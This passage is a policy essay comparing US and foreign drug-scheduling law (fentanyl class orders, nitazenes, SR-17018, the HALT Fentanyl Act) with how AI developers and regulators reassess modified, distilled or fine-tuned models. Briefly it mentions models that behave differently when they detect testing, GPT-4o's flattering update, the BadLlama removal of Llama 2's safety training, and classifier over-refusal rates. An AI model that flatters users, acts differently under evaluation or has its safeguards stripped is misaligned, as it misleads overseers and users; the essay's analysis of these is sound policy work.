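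The number of new analogues is better evidence that the order worked. DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after, and the later ones were much rarer. Laboratories had reported acryl fentanyl alone 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total reports for all 12. This is what one would expect if manufacturers had less reason to invent new versions.

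GAO did not try to establish the cause. It had only two years of data after the order, and China, then a major source of these drugs, had imposed its own class-wide control in May 2019. Prices and police priorities may also have changed. The threat of prosecution under the order could have deterred people, but by December 2020 federal prosecutors had reported only eight cases that used it. Congress made the class-wide scheduling permanent in July 2025, as Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports.

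British data suggest that control in the producing country matters more. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, compared the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls with the drugs found in people who had died. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022, after China banned them by structural class in May 2021. Britain had already banned those drugs, with little apparent effect. The comparison is only descriptive, and the data end in 2022.

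Even then, three of the 14 detections involved compounds outside the Chinese definition. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of "Indazole-3-Carboxamide" and "Isatin Acyl Hydrazone" (OXIZID)* reports that manufacturers moved to a new molecular core the ban did not cover. After Germany defined synthetic cannabinoids by their component parts, chemists found new side chains, according to *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material*. A class ban makes substitution harder, but the substitutes that appear are less like the drugs toxicologists know, and their effects are harder to predict.

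### Did nitazenes replace the controlled fentanyls?

Researchers often treat nitazenes as the main example of new drugs emerging after a class-wide ban. *In vitro structure–activity relationships and forensic case series* describes new opioids as emerging "in response to" class-wide bans on fentanyl analogues. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* more cautiously calls the bans "associated with" their emergence.

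The timing fits. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Nitazenes in the US's Unregulated Drug Supply* quotes a study in which US laboratory reports of nitazenes rose from 43 in 2019 to 1,905 in 2024, with the steepest rise by 2021. According to NDEWS's *Weekly Briefing Issue 256*, the United Nations drugs office found that by 2024 countries were reporting more new nitazenes than new fentanyl analogues. But that compares numbers of molecules, and a new molecule may have hardly any users.

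Nitazenes have not replaced fentanyl in the US market. DEA's *Nitazenes* (2025) calls the threat they pose "relatively small" compared with fentanyl, which still dominates. Fentanyl was never part of the class, because it was already in Schedule II. NDEWS (2026), a network that monitors drug trends, collected local reports in January. Kentucky described a decline in fatal overdoses involving nitazenes, and investigators in Atlanta had mostly found them mixed into what buyers thought was fentanyl. Nitazenes used this way add to the fentanyl trade more than they replace it. Meanwhile, carfentanil, a very potent fentanyl analogue, has returned. ABC7 Chicago's *Changing drug landscape* reports that agents seized more than 100,000 carfentanil pills in the Chicago region in two years.

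Other causes are plausible. Rock and colleagues note that researchers have linked the arrival of nitazenes in Britain in 2023 to a shortage of Afghan heroin as well as to controls on fentanyl analogues. The bans probably steered chemists looking for new opioids away from the fentanyl structure, but the evidence does not support the larger claim that users and dealers switched from controlled fentanyls to nitazenes.

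A similar explanation for cychlorphine fits the dates less well. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Super-Potent Synthetic Opioids Spread Across US Amid Fentanyl Crackdown*, summarizing a Bellingcat investigation, describes manufacturers shifting to "orphines", the family that includes cychlorphine, after China banned most nitazenes in mid-2025. But CFSRE had detected cychlorphine a year before the ban, and DEA had scheduled its relative brorphine in 2021. The ban may have increased demand for orphines, but it cannot explain why they first appeared.

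### What an AI analogue would be

The most ordinary candidate is an update that a developer releases under an old assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering, which the pre-release tests had not tracked. Flattery is not a weapons capability, but the episode shows that a model can change noticeably under the same name.

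A distilled model is closer to a drug analogue. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, so it reproduces much of the larger model's ability at a lower cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to train six small models. One of them outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning tests.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and make variants of it. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. The developer's assessment of how often the model refuses harmful requests does not apply to a copy modified in this way.

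OpenAI tried to deal with the problem of modified variants before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It made the larger model as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. DEA covered fentanyl's untested relatives by assuming that they were dangerous. OpenAI's test of the variant it was most worried about is better evidence, provided that outsiders cannot fine-tune the model much better than the company did.

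### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to be comprehensively assessed. A model met this test if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Because the comparison was with the last model fully assessed, small updates added up. For example, three successive 1.6-fold increases in effective compute make a 4.1-fold increase (1.6³), which is enough to require a new assessment.

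OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, relies more on judgment. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include distilled models and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. But someone has to test an update to find out whether its gains are unexpectedly large. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a new assessment may be misleading.

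California's law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The phrase resembles "substantially similar" in the analogue law, except that the company applies it to its own models and no jury is involved unless the state sues.

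The European Union has a more mechanical rule for people who modify someone else's model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier takes on the legal obligations of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much the original used, a fixed number replaces that figure. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet this test.

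The rule is easy to apply, but it measures computation rather than danger. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so a modifier would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to become a provider. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The people most likely to make an open-weight model dangerous are therefore among the least likely to fall under the rule. The rule probably makes more sense as a way to spare thousands of small businesses paperwork when they adapt a model for their own use.

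### Computing thresholds as proxies

AI laws classify models partly by the computing power used to train them, because regulators can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. For a standard language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total.

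Like chemical structure, training compute is a proxy for what the law is concerned with, and it has the same two kinds of error. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. Meta nevertheless described its performance as similar to that of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training.

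Under the European law, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The threshold therefore serves mainly to choose which models to examine first. The fentanyl class is less flexible, because a harmless substance stays in Schedule I until someone completes a separate process to remove it.

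New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Because this rule considers how a model was made, it would cover a capable small model that a simple count of operations would miss, but not one with a computing cost of $5 million or less.

### Proven avoidance and suspected avoidance

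The clearest case of a company designing a product around an AI rule is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400, and said openly that it met the government's test. A year later the government dropped the data rate from its test and measured processing performance instead. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Nvidia's redesigns were legal. As with the synthetic cannabinoids, each new rule led to a product designed to fall outside it.

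Nobody appears to have documented an AI developer deliberately keeping a model just under a computing threshold. Llama 3.3's size has another plausible explanation, since Meta already had a 70-billion-parameter model in its range. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which gives developers a good reason to distil or shrink them even if no law mentions size.

Disputes about labels are harder to settle. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 was better than some earlier OpenAI models, especially at coding, but was not the company's most capable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its model card, which summarised the model's testing, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency.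 Google said it had tested the model before release.

In both cases, the company released the model without the usual document and used a label to justify this. It is unclear whether either company chose the label to avoid scrutiny or skipped tests it would otherwise have done. The labels still matter, because a commitment that applies only to "frontier" models or full releases is weak if the company decides what counts as either.

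### Stronger by design

A drug maker who changes a molecule to escape the schedules wants the new drug to have the same effect as the old one. Similarity to a scheduled drug is therefore a reason to suspect danger, and both the analogue law and the class order rely on this inference. AI developers usually change a model to make it more capable, so a new model's similarity to a safe older one is weak evidence that the new one is safe too.

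The inference is stronger when it runs from a model to a more capable successor. If a developer could not rule out that the first model had crossed a threshold, it has even less reason to rule this out for the successor. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Fable 5.1 and CB-1. A rule could require successors to keep the safeguards of the model they replace unless tests justify removing them. This would achieve some of what a class order does, without requiring anyone to define a class by its structure.

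Such a rule would not reach a distilled copy made by another company, or an open-weight model fine-tuned by a stranger. The maker of either one, like the maker of a drug analogue, may well want the same effect from a different product, and the original developer may not know that the copy exists. DEA at least gets samples of new drugs from police seizures, whereas a fine-tuned model on someone's own computer may never be tested in a laboratory.

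## What a provisional classification costs while it lasts

DEA gets samples of a new drug from police seizures, but a university chemist needs permission to study it once it is in Schedule I. That burden is part of *C*, the loss from controlling something harmless, in the decision rule. It also slows the studies that could show that the drug is harmless or useful.

### What a laboratory has to do

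A scientist must first get authorization from her state and her university or hospital. The state may require a licence and inspect the laboratory, and if the study involves people, an ethics board must approve it. She then applies to the DEA, listing her qualifications, the substances and amounts she wants, where she will keep them and how she will secure them.

As the GAO described the process in 2021, the DEA has seven days to forward a complete research application to the FDA, which judges the scientific merit of the proposed study. The FDA has 21 days to review laboratory and animal studies and 30 days to review studies in people. The DEA then inspects the premises and checks the backgrounds of everyone who will handle the drug.

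Once registered, the scientist must store the drug securely, keep inventories and records, and renew her registration every year. If she wants a larger amount, a newly scheduled substance or a different research protocol, she must repeat a similar process. The rules also cover people who only want to identify the drug. DEA's August 2026 order on the three kratom-related compounds applies to anyone who uses them in teaching or "chemical analysis".

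GAO obtained processing times for the 28 applications to study fentanyl-related substances between February 2018 and January 2020:

| Stage | Median days | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant completes the application | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| DEA forwards it to the FDA | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| FDA reviews and approves it | 29 | 8 | 141 |
| Whole federal review, from complete application to result | 56 | 19 | 216 |

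Two months is tolerable, but the table doesn't include the time needed for state and university approvals. Officials at the National Institutes of Health and some research organizations told GAO that getting every approval can take more than a year. An emergency order lasts two years, so a scientist who started applying on the first day could have less than a year to do the study before the order was due to end.

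Some of the delay comes from applicants' mistakes. According to DEA, 70 percent of the registration applications it received in 2019 were incomplete. DEA officials conceded that the agency could explain the requirements better.

### The 28 approvals

DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances, and it told GAO that there had been no impediments to such research. But that figure doesn't include would-be researchers who never applied.

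Nineteen of the 28 already had a Schedule I registration and only wanted to modify it, while the other nine were new. One researcher at a small institution told GAO that he had no registration because he could not manage the process without the support staff that larger universities have. Research organizations said that students and junior scientists tend to choose drugs that don't require this registration, and some mentioned the stigma of working with a substance that the government officially regards as having no medical use.

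Of the 27 research registrations still active in mid-2020, 13 were for detecting the substances. The other 14 were for pharmacology, in some cases along with synthesis, and six of those 14 were for work under contract to DEA. That left eight registrations for independent research into what the drugs do, for a class with potentially thousands of members.

The critics' evidence has gaps as well. GAO relied on 11 research organizations and a selection of published articles, and did not interview the 28 applicants. Nobody counted the projects that people abandoned, and perhaps few scientists would have wanted to study obscure fentanyl-related substances even without scheduling. DEA also pointed out that when a whole class is scheduled, a scientist with a broadly written protocol can add new members of the class without modifying her registration each time.

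Several research organizations described a "catch-22" in which a drug needs evidence of medical value to leave Schedule I, but being in Schedule I makes that evidence harder to collect. This is probably a bigger problem for new drugs than for old ones. Scientists had studied heroin for decades before 1970, whereas only a handful of laboratories may be interested in a compound that first appeared last year.

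Congress has since relaxed some of these rules. The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 made the scheduling of the fentanyl class permanent, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that it also set new registration requirements for research on Schedule I drugs in general. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years and an Act* (2026) reports that an institution can now run a study at several sites under one licence. A scientist who already has a Schedule I registration can also continue studying a drug that DEA has just scheduled if she applies to add it within 90 days. GAO's processing times therefore come from a somewhat slower system than the present one.

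### SR-17018

The dispute over SR-17018 is the best recent example of these drawbacks, because scientists were already studying the compound when DEA proposed to schedule it. On July 29, 2026, two of its three inventors, the pharmacologist Laura Bohn and the medicinal chemist Thomas Bannister, petitioned DEA to leave it out of the cychlorphine order. Otherwise, they asked DEA to consider SR-17018 separately and wait at least 180 days.

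Bohn and Bannister (2026) objected mainly that DEA had pooled the evidence on four drugs. Police laboratories had made 265 reports of the four, but 225 were of cychlorphine and only two were of SR-17018. All 49 deaths in DEA's notice involved cychlorphine, as did the one published case of a non-fatal overdose. The law allows an emergency order when scheduling "a substance" is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard, so the petitioners argued that DEA had to show a hazard from SR-17018 itself.

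DEA had some evidence about SR-17018. The compound acts on the same receptor as the other three, and a drug-checking programme had found it in several West Coast samples in February. DEA also cited online discussions. According to the petitioners, DEA portrayed people as taking SR-17018 to reset their tolerance so that other opioids would later give them more euphoria.

A federally funded monitoring network had read similar discussions in November 2025 and described them differently. People wrote that they were using SR-17018 to stop taking fentanyl, heroin or methadone, and that it eased withdrawal with little euphoria. Reddit posts are poor evidence that a treatment works, but if even some of these people are right, scheduling creates a further risk that they will go back to fentanyl when they can no longer get the compound.

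The animal research on SR-17018 is encouraging but mixed. In a 2017 study in mice, the gap between the dose that relieved pain and the dose that slowed breathing was 5 to 20 times wider than for morphine or fentanyl. In a 2020 study, SR-17018 prevented withdrawal in morphine-tolerant mice. Later studies found that higher doses slow breathing, and one from 2022 found signs that the compound could be addictive. Bohn and Bannister compare it to buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction whose effects level off as the dose rises. Buprenorphine is in Schedule III, and DEA cannot place a drug in that schedule by emergency order.

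Bohn and Bannister have a financial interest in the patent, and their petition lists lost licensing opportunities among the injuries they expect. They also acknowledge that taking SR-17018 without supervision can be seriously dangerous. Their prediction that Schedule I status could "functionally halt" work on the compound may be too pessimistic now that registered scientists can continue while DEA considers their applications. Laboratories with no Schedule I registration would not have that protection, and the small group of outside collaborators and suppliers that a new compound depends on might lose interest.

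On August 19, Murti (2026, *TAKE ACTION*) asked SSDP's supporters to lobby Congress against scheduling SR-17018. DEA published the order eight days later with SR-17018 still in it. The "legal challenge" in the headline of SSDP's statement was the request to DEA, and no court appears to have ruled on the listing. SR-17018 remains in Schedule I, and the order can last until August 2028.

Based on the published numbers, the petitioners had the better argument about timing. There were only two police reports in more than a year, so DEA could probably have waited 180 days and still acted quickly if the drug began to spread. The best reply is that sellers might have switched to a fourth orphine if DEA had banned only three. DEA used that reasoning for MGM-16, but a mistaken ban on SR-17018 would do much more harm because, unlike MGM-16, it had 27 published articles and an active federal research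 grant.

### Prison for an untested substance

Under the analogue law, a defendant can argue that a substance does not have an effect similar to a scheduled drug's. Class-wide scheduling removes that defence, because prosecutors only have to show that the substance fits the class definition. Civil rights groups and federal public defenders told GAO that people could therefore go to prison over a substance that is inactive or even blocks the effects of opioids.

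Dealing in 10 grams of a mixture containing a detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue carries a minimum sentence of five years, and 100 grams carries a minimum of ten. If someone dies or is seriously injured, the minimum is 20 years. For fentanyl itself, the ten-year minimum starts at 400 grams. These weights include whatever else is in the mixture, so a 100-gram bag of heroin with a tenth of a gram of an untested analogue in it counts the same as 100 grams of the pure analogue. Some defendants did not know the analogue was there.

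Most Schedule I drugs have no such weight thresholds. Someone who sells SR-17018 faces up to 20 years in federal prison but usually no minimum, and a first offence of simple possession carries up to one year.

One organization knew of at least three people charged with Schedule I offences after 2018 over benzylfentanyl, which has no pharmacological effect. Prosecutors sought the mandatory minimum in one case. The class order did not clearly cause these charges, since DEA had deliberately written the definition to exclude benzylfentanyl, and GAO does not explain how the charges came about. The cases suggest that prosecutors may not notice when a fentanyl-like name belongs to an inactive drug. Justice Department officials thought it unlikely that anyone would be prosecuted over an inactive member of the class. They said they would consult DEA's chemists if it happened, but they had no written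 guidance for such cases.

Few people seem to have been affected so far, since prosecutors had reported few cases under the class order by the end of 2020. But each of them could spend years in prison, and descheduling the drug later would not automatically undo a conviction.

### Refused questions and extra computing

No one goes to prison over a precautionary AI designation, and its burdens are mostly small and spread over many users. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it acknowledged that they might "occasionally affect legitimate queries" and would add "moderate compute overhead". Anthropic did not quantify either effect in the announcement.

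Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a first prototype resisted jailbreaks well but refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. An improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, reports that a newer design wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and increased computing requirements by about 1 percent. The newer design needed less computing power because it screened every exchange with a very lightweight check on the model's internal activity and sent only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier.

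These averages understate how often models wrongly refuse biologists. If 2 percent of conversations are about biology and all the wrong refusals fall among them, an overall rate of 0.38 percent would mean refusing 19 percent of biology conversations, and a rate of 0.05 percent would mean refusing 2.5 percent. Wrong refusals are probably less concentrated than that, but a virologist could still find a model nearly unusable for some of her work even when the company's overall rate is very low.

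There is little independent evidence about wrong refusals. They can't have hindered the novices much in the computer-based biology trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, since most of the novices easily got even information relevant to misuse. But few of them used Opus 4, so the trial is weak evidence about models under ASL-3.

A refusal is also less final than a Schedule I listing. The user can rephrase the question, look up the answer or try another company's model. When Claude Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model, a user with a harmless question got a somewhat worse answer and perhaps lost some time.

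### Restricted release and vetted users

Users lose more when a company holds back the model itself. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in its own coding products in February 2026 but delayed access for developers who wanted to build it into their software. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It withheld the model from almost everyone else, mainly because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Those left without it included security staff at smaller companies that attackers might target.

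Companies try to reduce these burdens by placing fewer restrictions on approved users. With GPT-5, OpenAI announced a special access programme for organizations in biodefence and the life sciences, in which the model would withhold only the information most useful for making weapons. It also set up a programme in which people verify their identity to get fuller use of its models for security work. Anthropic's classifier exemptions and Mythos models serve the same purpose.

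In these programmes, as in DEA registration, someone checks who the applicants are, what they plan to do and whether they can keep dangerous material secure. An AI company can probably decide faster, since it doesn't have to wait for a state licence or inspect premises. But federal rules give DEA and the FDA deadlines for reviewing an application, and Congress can change the process if it works badly. A biologist whom OpenAI turns down has no comparable rules to rely on. Programmes meant for organizations also leave out independent researchers, much as DEA's paperwork deterred the scientist at a small institution.

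The companies do not appear to publish how many people apply, how long they wait or how many are refused. Even a perfect approval rate would have the same weakness as DEA's 28 out of 28.

### Who can go on testing

DEA's own laboratories can keep analysing a drug after an emergency order, but outside scientists need registrations, even if they are under contract to DEA. The order on SR-17018 makes work harder for outside scientists, including those most eager to show that the compound is useful.

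After a company designates its own model, its staff can still run the version without safeguards, and the company can lift the safeguards if the model turns out not to need them. Outsiders can run comparable tests only with the company's permission. For instance, the large laboratory trial of novices used models with their safety classifiers turned off, an option ordinary customers do not have.

The company also pays for the extra computing and loses some business from frustrated customers, so it has a financial reason to find out whether the safeguards are necessary. That reason was stronger when the classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model. When they add only 1 percent, a company may well decide that leaving them on is cheaper than paying for a trial large enough to justify turning them off.

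## Time limits, extensions and permanence

An AI company can keep its safeguards for as long as it likes if that is cheaper than testing whether it needs them, but a DEA emergency order ends on a fixed date unless somebody acts. This kind of rule, called a sunset clause, mainly changes who has to act. Normally, people who want a restriction lifted must persuade an official to lift it, and if the official is too busy, the restriction stays. Under a sunset clause, the restriction ends unless the official acts in time to keep it.

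Legislators can also make scheduling the default if an agency fails to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) describes a law from 2000 in which Congress told the Attorney General to schedule the sedative GHB by a deadline. If the Attorney General missed it, GHB would count as scheduled.

Whether an expiry date leads anyone to gather evidence depends largely on what renewal requires. An official who can renew an order with a signature may keep renewing it without new evidence. US drug law has had one renewal rule that required the agency to start a full scientific review and another that imposed no requirements.

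### The two-year limit

When Congress created the emergency power in 1984, an order could last one year, with a possible extension of six months. Congress doubled both periods in 2012, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, a customs information site. An order can now last up to three years, including the extension.

DEA can extend a temporary scheduling order for a third year only if proceedings to schedule the drug permanently are already under way, which means that the eight-factor analysis must have begun. DEA does not have to show by then that the drug is dangerous. But if it has not begun a permanent review within two years, the temporary order expires and the drug is no longer controlled.

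DEA used the extra year for seven fentanyl-related substances. It began the process of permanently scheduling them in 2023, as Filter reports, and in December 2024 it extended their temporary control until the end of 2025 or until that process was complete. DEA finished the process in September 2025.

### Ten extensions for the fentanyl class

The order covering the whole fentanyl class took effect on February 6, 2018, for two years. DEA never started permanent proceedings for the class, so it could not extend the order for a third year. Congress extended it instead, the first time on the day it was due to end. Filter attributes the extensions to DEA, which had no power to make them. *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances* (Lampe and Sacco, 2023) lists the first eight extensions, and Congress later added two more.

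| | Law | New end date | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act | May 6, 2021 | 15 months |
| 2 | Extending Temporary Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act | October 22, 2021 | 5½ months |
| 3 | Extending Government Funding and Delivering Emergency Assistance Act | January 28, 2022 | 14 weeks |
| 4 | Further Extending Government Funding Act | February 18, 2022 | 3 weeks |
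| 5 | Further Additional Extending Government Funding Act | March 11, 2022 | 3 weeks |
| 6 | Extension of Continuing Appropriations Act, 2022 | March 15, 2022 | 4 days |
| 7 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022 | December 31, 2022 | 9½ months |
| 8 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 | December 31, 2024 | 2 years |
| 9 | American Relief Act, 2025 | March 31, 2025 | 3 months |
| 10 | Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 6 months |

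The last eight extensions were clauses in laws that funded the government. Their length mostly followed the budget talks rather than new scientific findings about the drugs, and one lasted four days. A legislator who thought the class too broad would usually have had to vote against the whole funding bill to oppose an extension.

Congress asked for evidence once, in the first extension law. The *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act* required GAO to study the class order and to recommend, among other things, how to remove harmless substances quickly. GAO reported in April 2021, and Congress then extended the order nine more times.

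Even at the end, Congress was renewing the class order without knowing how often prosecutors used it. The US Sentencing Commission's regular figures do not separate substances covered by the order from fentanyl analogues that DEA had scheduled by name. Special counts found two people sentenced for trafficking substances covered by the order in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, but the Congressional Research Service had no figures for later years when it reviewed the data in June 2025.

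Under *Touby*, a defendant can challenge an emergency order in a criminal trial. Filter's *Why Would the Temporary Class-Wide Fentanyl Bans Ever Expire?* therefore goes too far in objecting that courts cannot review temporary orders, so Congress could keep a ban out of court forever by renewing it. But once Congress had extended the fentanyl order by statute, a defendant would probably have found it harder to argue that DEA should never have issued it.

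### Why nobody did an eight-factor analysis of the class

In January 2020 Brett Giroir, then the assistant secretary for health, testified that nobody had asked the FDA for an eight-factor analysis of the class, and that the agency might not be able to produce one. DEA asked HHS for a recommendation later that year, but the FDA, which does this work for HHS, decided it could not make one. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, explained why at a December 2021 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Overdose Crisis* (2021).

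He told the committee that the class was too large and that the FDA had data on the effects of fewer than 30 members. Some of those did not activate the mu-opioid receptor as fentanyl does. HHS had analysed 15 members by March 2021, and all were active opioids, which had made the structural definition look more accurate than it was.

The eight factors are also poorly suited to a class of mostly hypothetical drugs. Two of them concern how people abuse the drug and how widespread the abuse is. A White House official told the same hearing that chemists might be able to make as many as 4,800 fentanyl analogues through fairly simple changes to the molecule. Nobody has taken most of these, so they have no pattern of abuse to analyse.

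DEA could still analyse members of the class one at a time. In December 2023 it permanently scheduled nine of them by name, after an HHS recommendation and its own eight-factor review. DEA found that all nine bind to and activate the mu-opioid receptor, and that none has an accepted medical use. The nine had been in Schedule I under the class order for almost six years, so the rule gave their scheduling a basis in evidence instead of assumption without changing what anyone could legally do with them.

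If DEA had tried to make the whole class permanent without such findings, a court might have struck the rule down. Congress does not have to follow the criteria in the Controlled Substances Act when it passes a new law, so it could schedule the class without an analysis, and both DEA and HHS asked it to do so.

### The quick exit that Congress left out

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed permanently placing fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class, with a fast process for removing individual substances from that schedule. HHS would oversee removals, focusing on how a substance acts at the mu-opioid receptor. A substance found not to have a high potential for abuse would leave Schedule I, and federal courts could then reduce or cancel the sentences of people convicted over it.

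The SAFE Act, a bill introduced in January 2023, would have put deadlines on this idea. If HHS sent DEA an evaluation showing that a substance had less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedule V, DEA would have had to remove it from the schedules within 90 days. If the evaluation showed only that it had less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II, DEA would have had the same 90 days to move it to Schedule III. People could also have petitioned for a review. The bill would have made the scheduling of the class permanent, but control of each untested member would in effect have stayed provisional.

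Nora Volkow, who directed the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told the 2021 hearing that some substances in the class might help treat pain, addiction or even fentanyl overdoses. Republicans on the committee mainly criticised another part of the proposal, which exempted most offences involving the class from weight-based mandatory minimum sentences. Brett Guthrie, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, thought the exemption would encourage cartels to develop more variants. The quick exit was in the same proposal, and it seems to have failed more because of the sentencing dispute than because anyone made a strong case against it.

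The rival HALT Fentanyl Act used nearly the same definition of the class but included no fast procedure for removing substances from it and no exemption from the mandatory minimum sentences. It passed the House in 2023 but stalled in the Senate. At the end of 2024, a bipartisan deal for another two-year extension collapsed, and Congress passed a three-month extension instead.

Congress took up the bill again in 2025 under pressure from the new deadline. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), Bob Latta, one of the bill's sponsors, predicted that if the order expired, traffickers would sell deadlier drugs and more Americans would die. Another supporter had exaggerated in 2021 by warning that the class would become "street legal" on expiry. Prosecutors could still have used the analogue law, and DEA could have scheduled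 new members by name, but both methods were slower and less certain than the class order.

Senator Cory Booker offered several amendments in March 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). One would have limited the class to substances that laboratory tests had shown to activate the mu-opioid receptor. Another would have required a yearly report naming any members that researchers had found to be less dangerous or medically useful. Neither became part of the law. The Senate passed the bill by 84 votes to 16 (Drug Policy Alliance, *Parents, Police, and Advocates Condemn Senate Passage of HALT Fentanyl Act*, 2025). The Alliance, which campaigns against punitive drug laws, objected that the bill classified every member permanently without testing any for medical benefits. In their fact sheet, the sponsors promised an end to the "game of whack-a-mole" that Congress had played with its extensions (Senate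 Judiciary Committee, *The Halt All Lethal Trafficking of (HALT) Fentanyl Act*).

The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) became law on July 16, about seven years and five months after the two-year order began. A chemist who finds that a substance in the class is harmless must now either petition DEA and wait for the ordinary procedure, which can take years, or persuade Congress to change the law. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that several earlier or competing bills would have created a faster route.

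The Act excludes substances that DEA has scheduled individually, and by then the agency had put the seven relatives of fentanyl under their own temporary controls. According to Filter, those seven stayed on temporary status until September. For two months, therefore, US law had permanent controls on thousands of untested substances but only temporary controls on the seven that DEA had been reviewing individually.

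### Britain's one-year orders

Britain introduced temporary class drug orders in 2011. The home secretary can make one if a drug is being misused, or is likely to be, and the misuse could be harmful. The minister must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts, or have received a recommendation from it. The council cannot veto the order, but after giving its initial advice it has the rest of the order's one-year term to prepare a fuller assessment. Parliament must approve the order within 40 sitting days or it lapses.

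A British order lasts no more than 12 months, half as long as an American one. It cannot be extended, but ministers can make a new order by repeating the same steps. They did so in 2016 for methiopropamine, a stimulant, when the council wanted more time to collect evidence.

In Britain, someone who supplies a drug covered by a temporary order can go to prison for up to 14 years. Simple possession is not an offence, although the police can search people for the drug and confiscate it. If the drug turns out to be harmless, no users will have been convicted of possessing it. In the United States, an emergency order makes possession a crime immediately.

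Britain has needed these orders less since 2016, when the Psychoactive Substances Act banned the supply of nearly all psychoactive substances, with exemptions for some such as alcohol and caffeine. The ban has no expiry date, but possession outside prison is generally legal unless the person intends to supply the drug.

### New Zealand's test of low risk

New Zealand began issuing temporary bans in 2011, mostly against synthetic cannabinoids. A minister could ban a substance for a year by publishing a notice, and could extend the ban once, for up to another year. The first notices dated from August 2011, so even with a full extension they would expire in August 2013.

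Parliament met that deadline with a different system. The Psychoactive Substances Act of July 2013 banned all new psychoactive products by default but let a manufacturer win approval to sell one by showing that it posed "no more than a low risk of harm". A regulator no longer had to prove that each new chemical was dangerous, and sellers gained nothing by altering a molecule, because the altered version would need its own approval.

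The government allowed around 40 existing products to stay on sale while their makers prepared the evidence. This cut the number of shops sharply but concentrated the remaining trade in a few places, where residents complained about addicted customers and disorder. In May 2014, with an election approaching, Parliament withdrew all the interim approvals at once. It also barred the regulator from relying on animal tests to approve a product, after a campaign against testing recreational drugs on animals.

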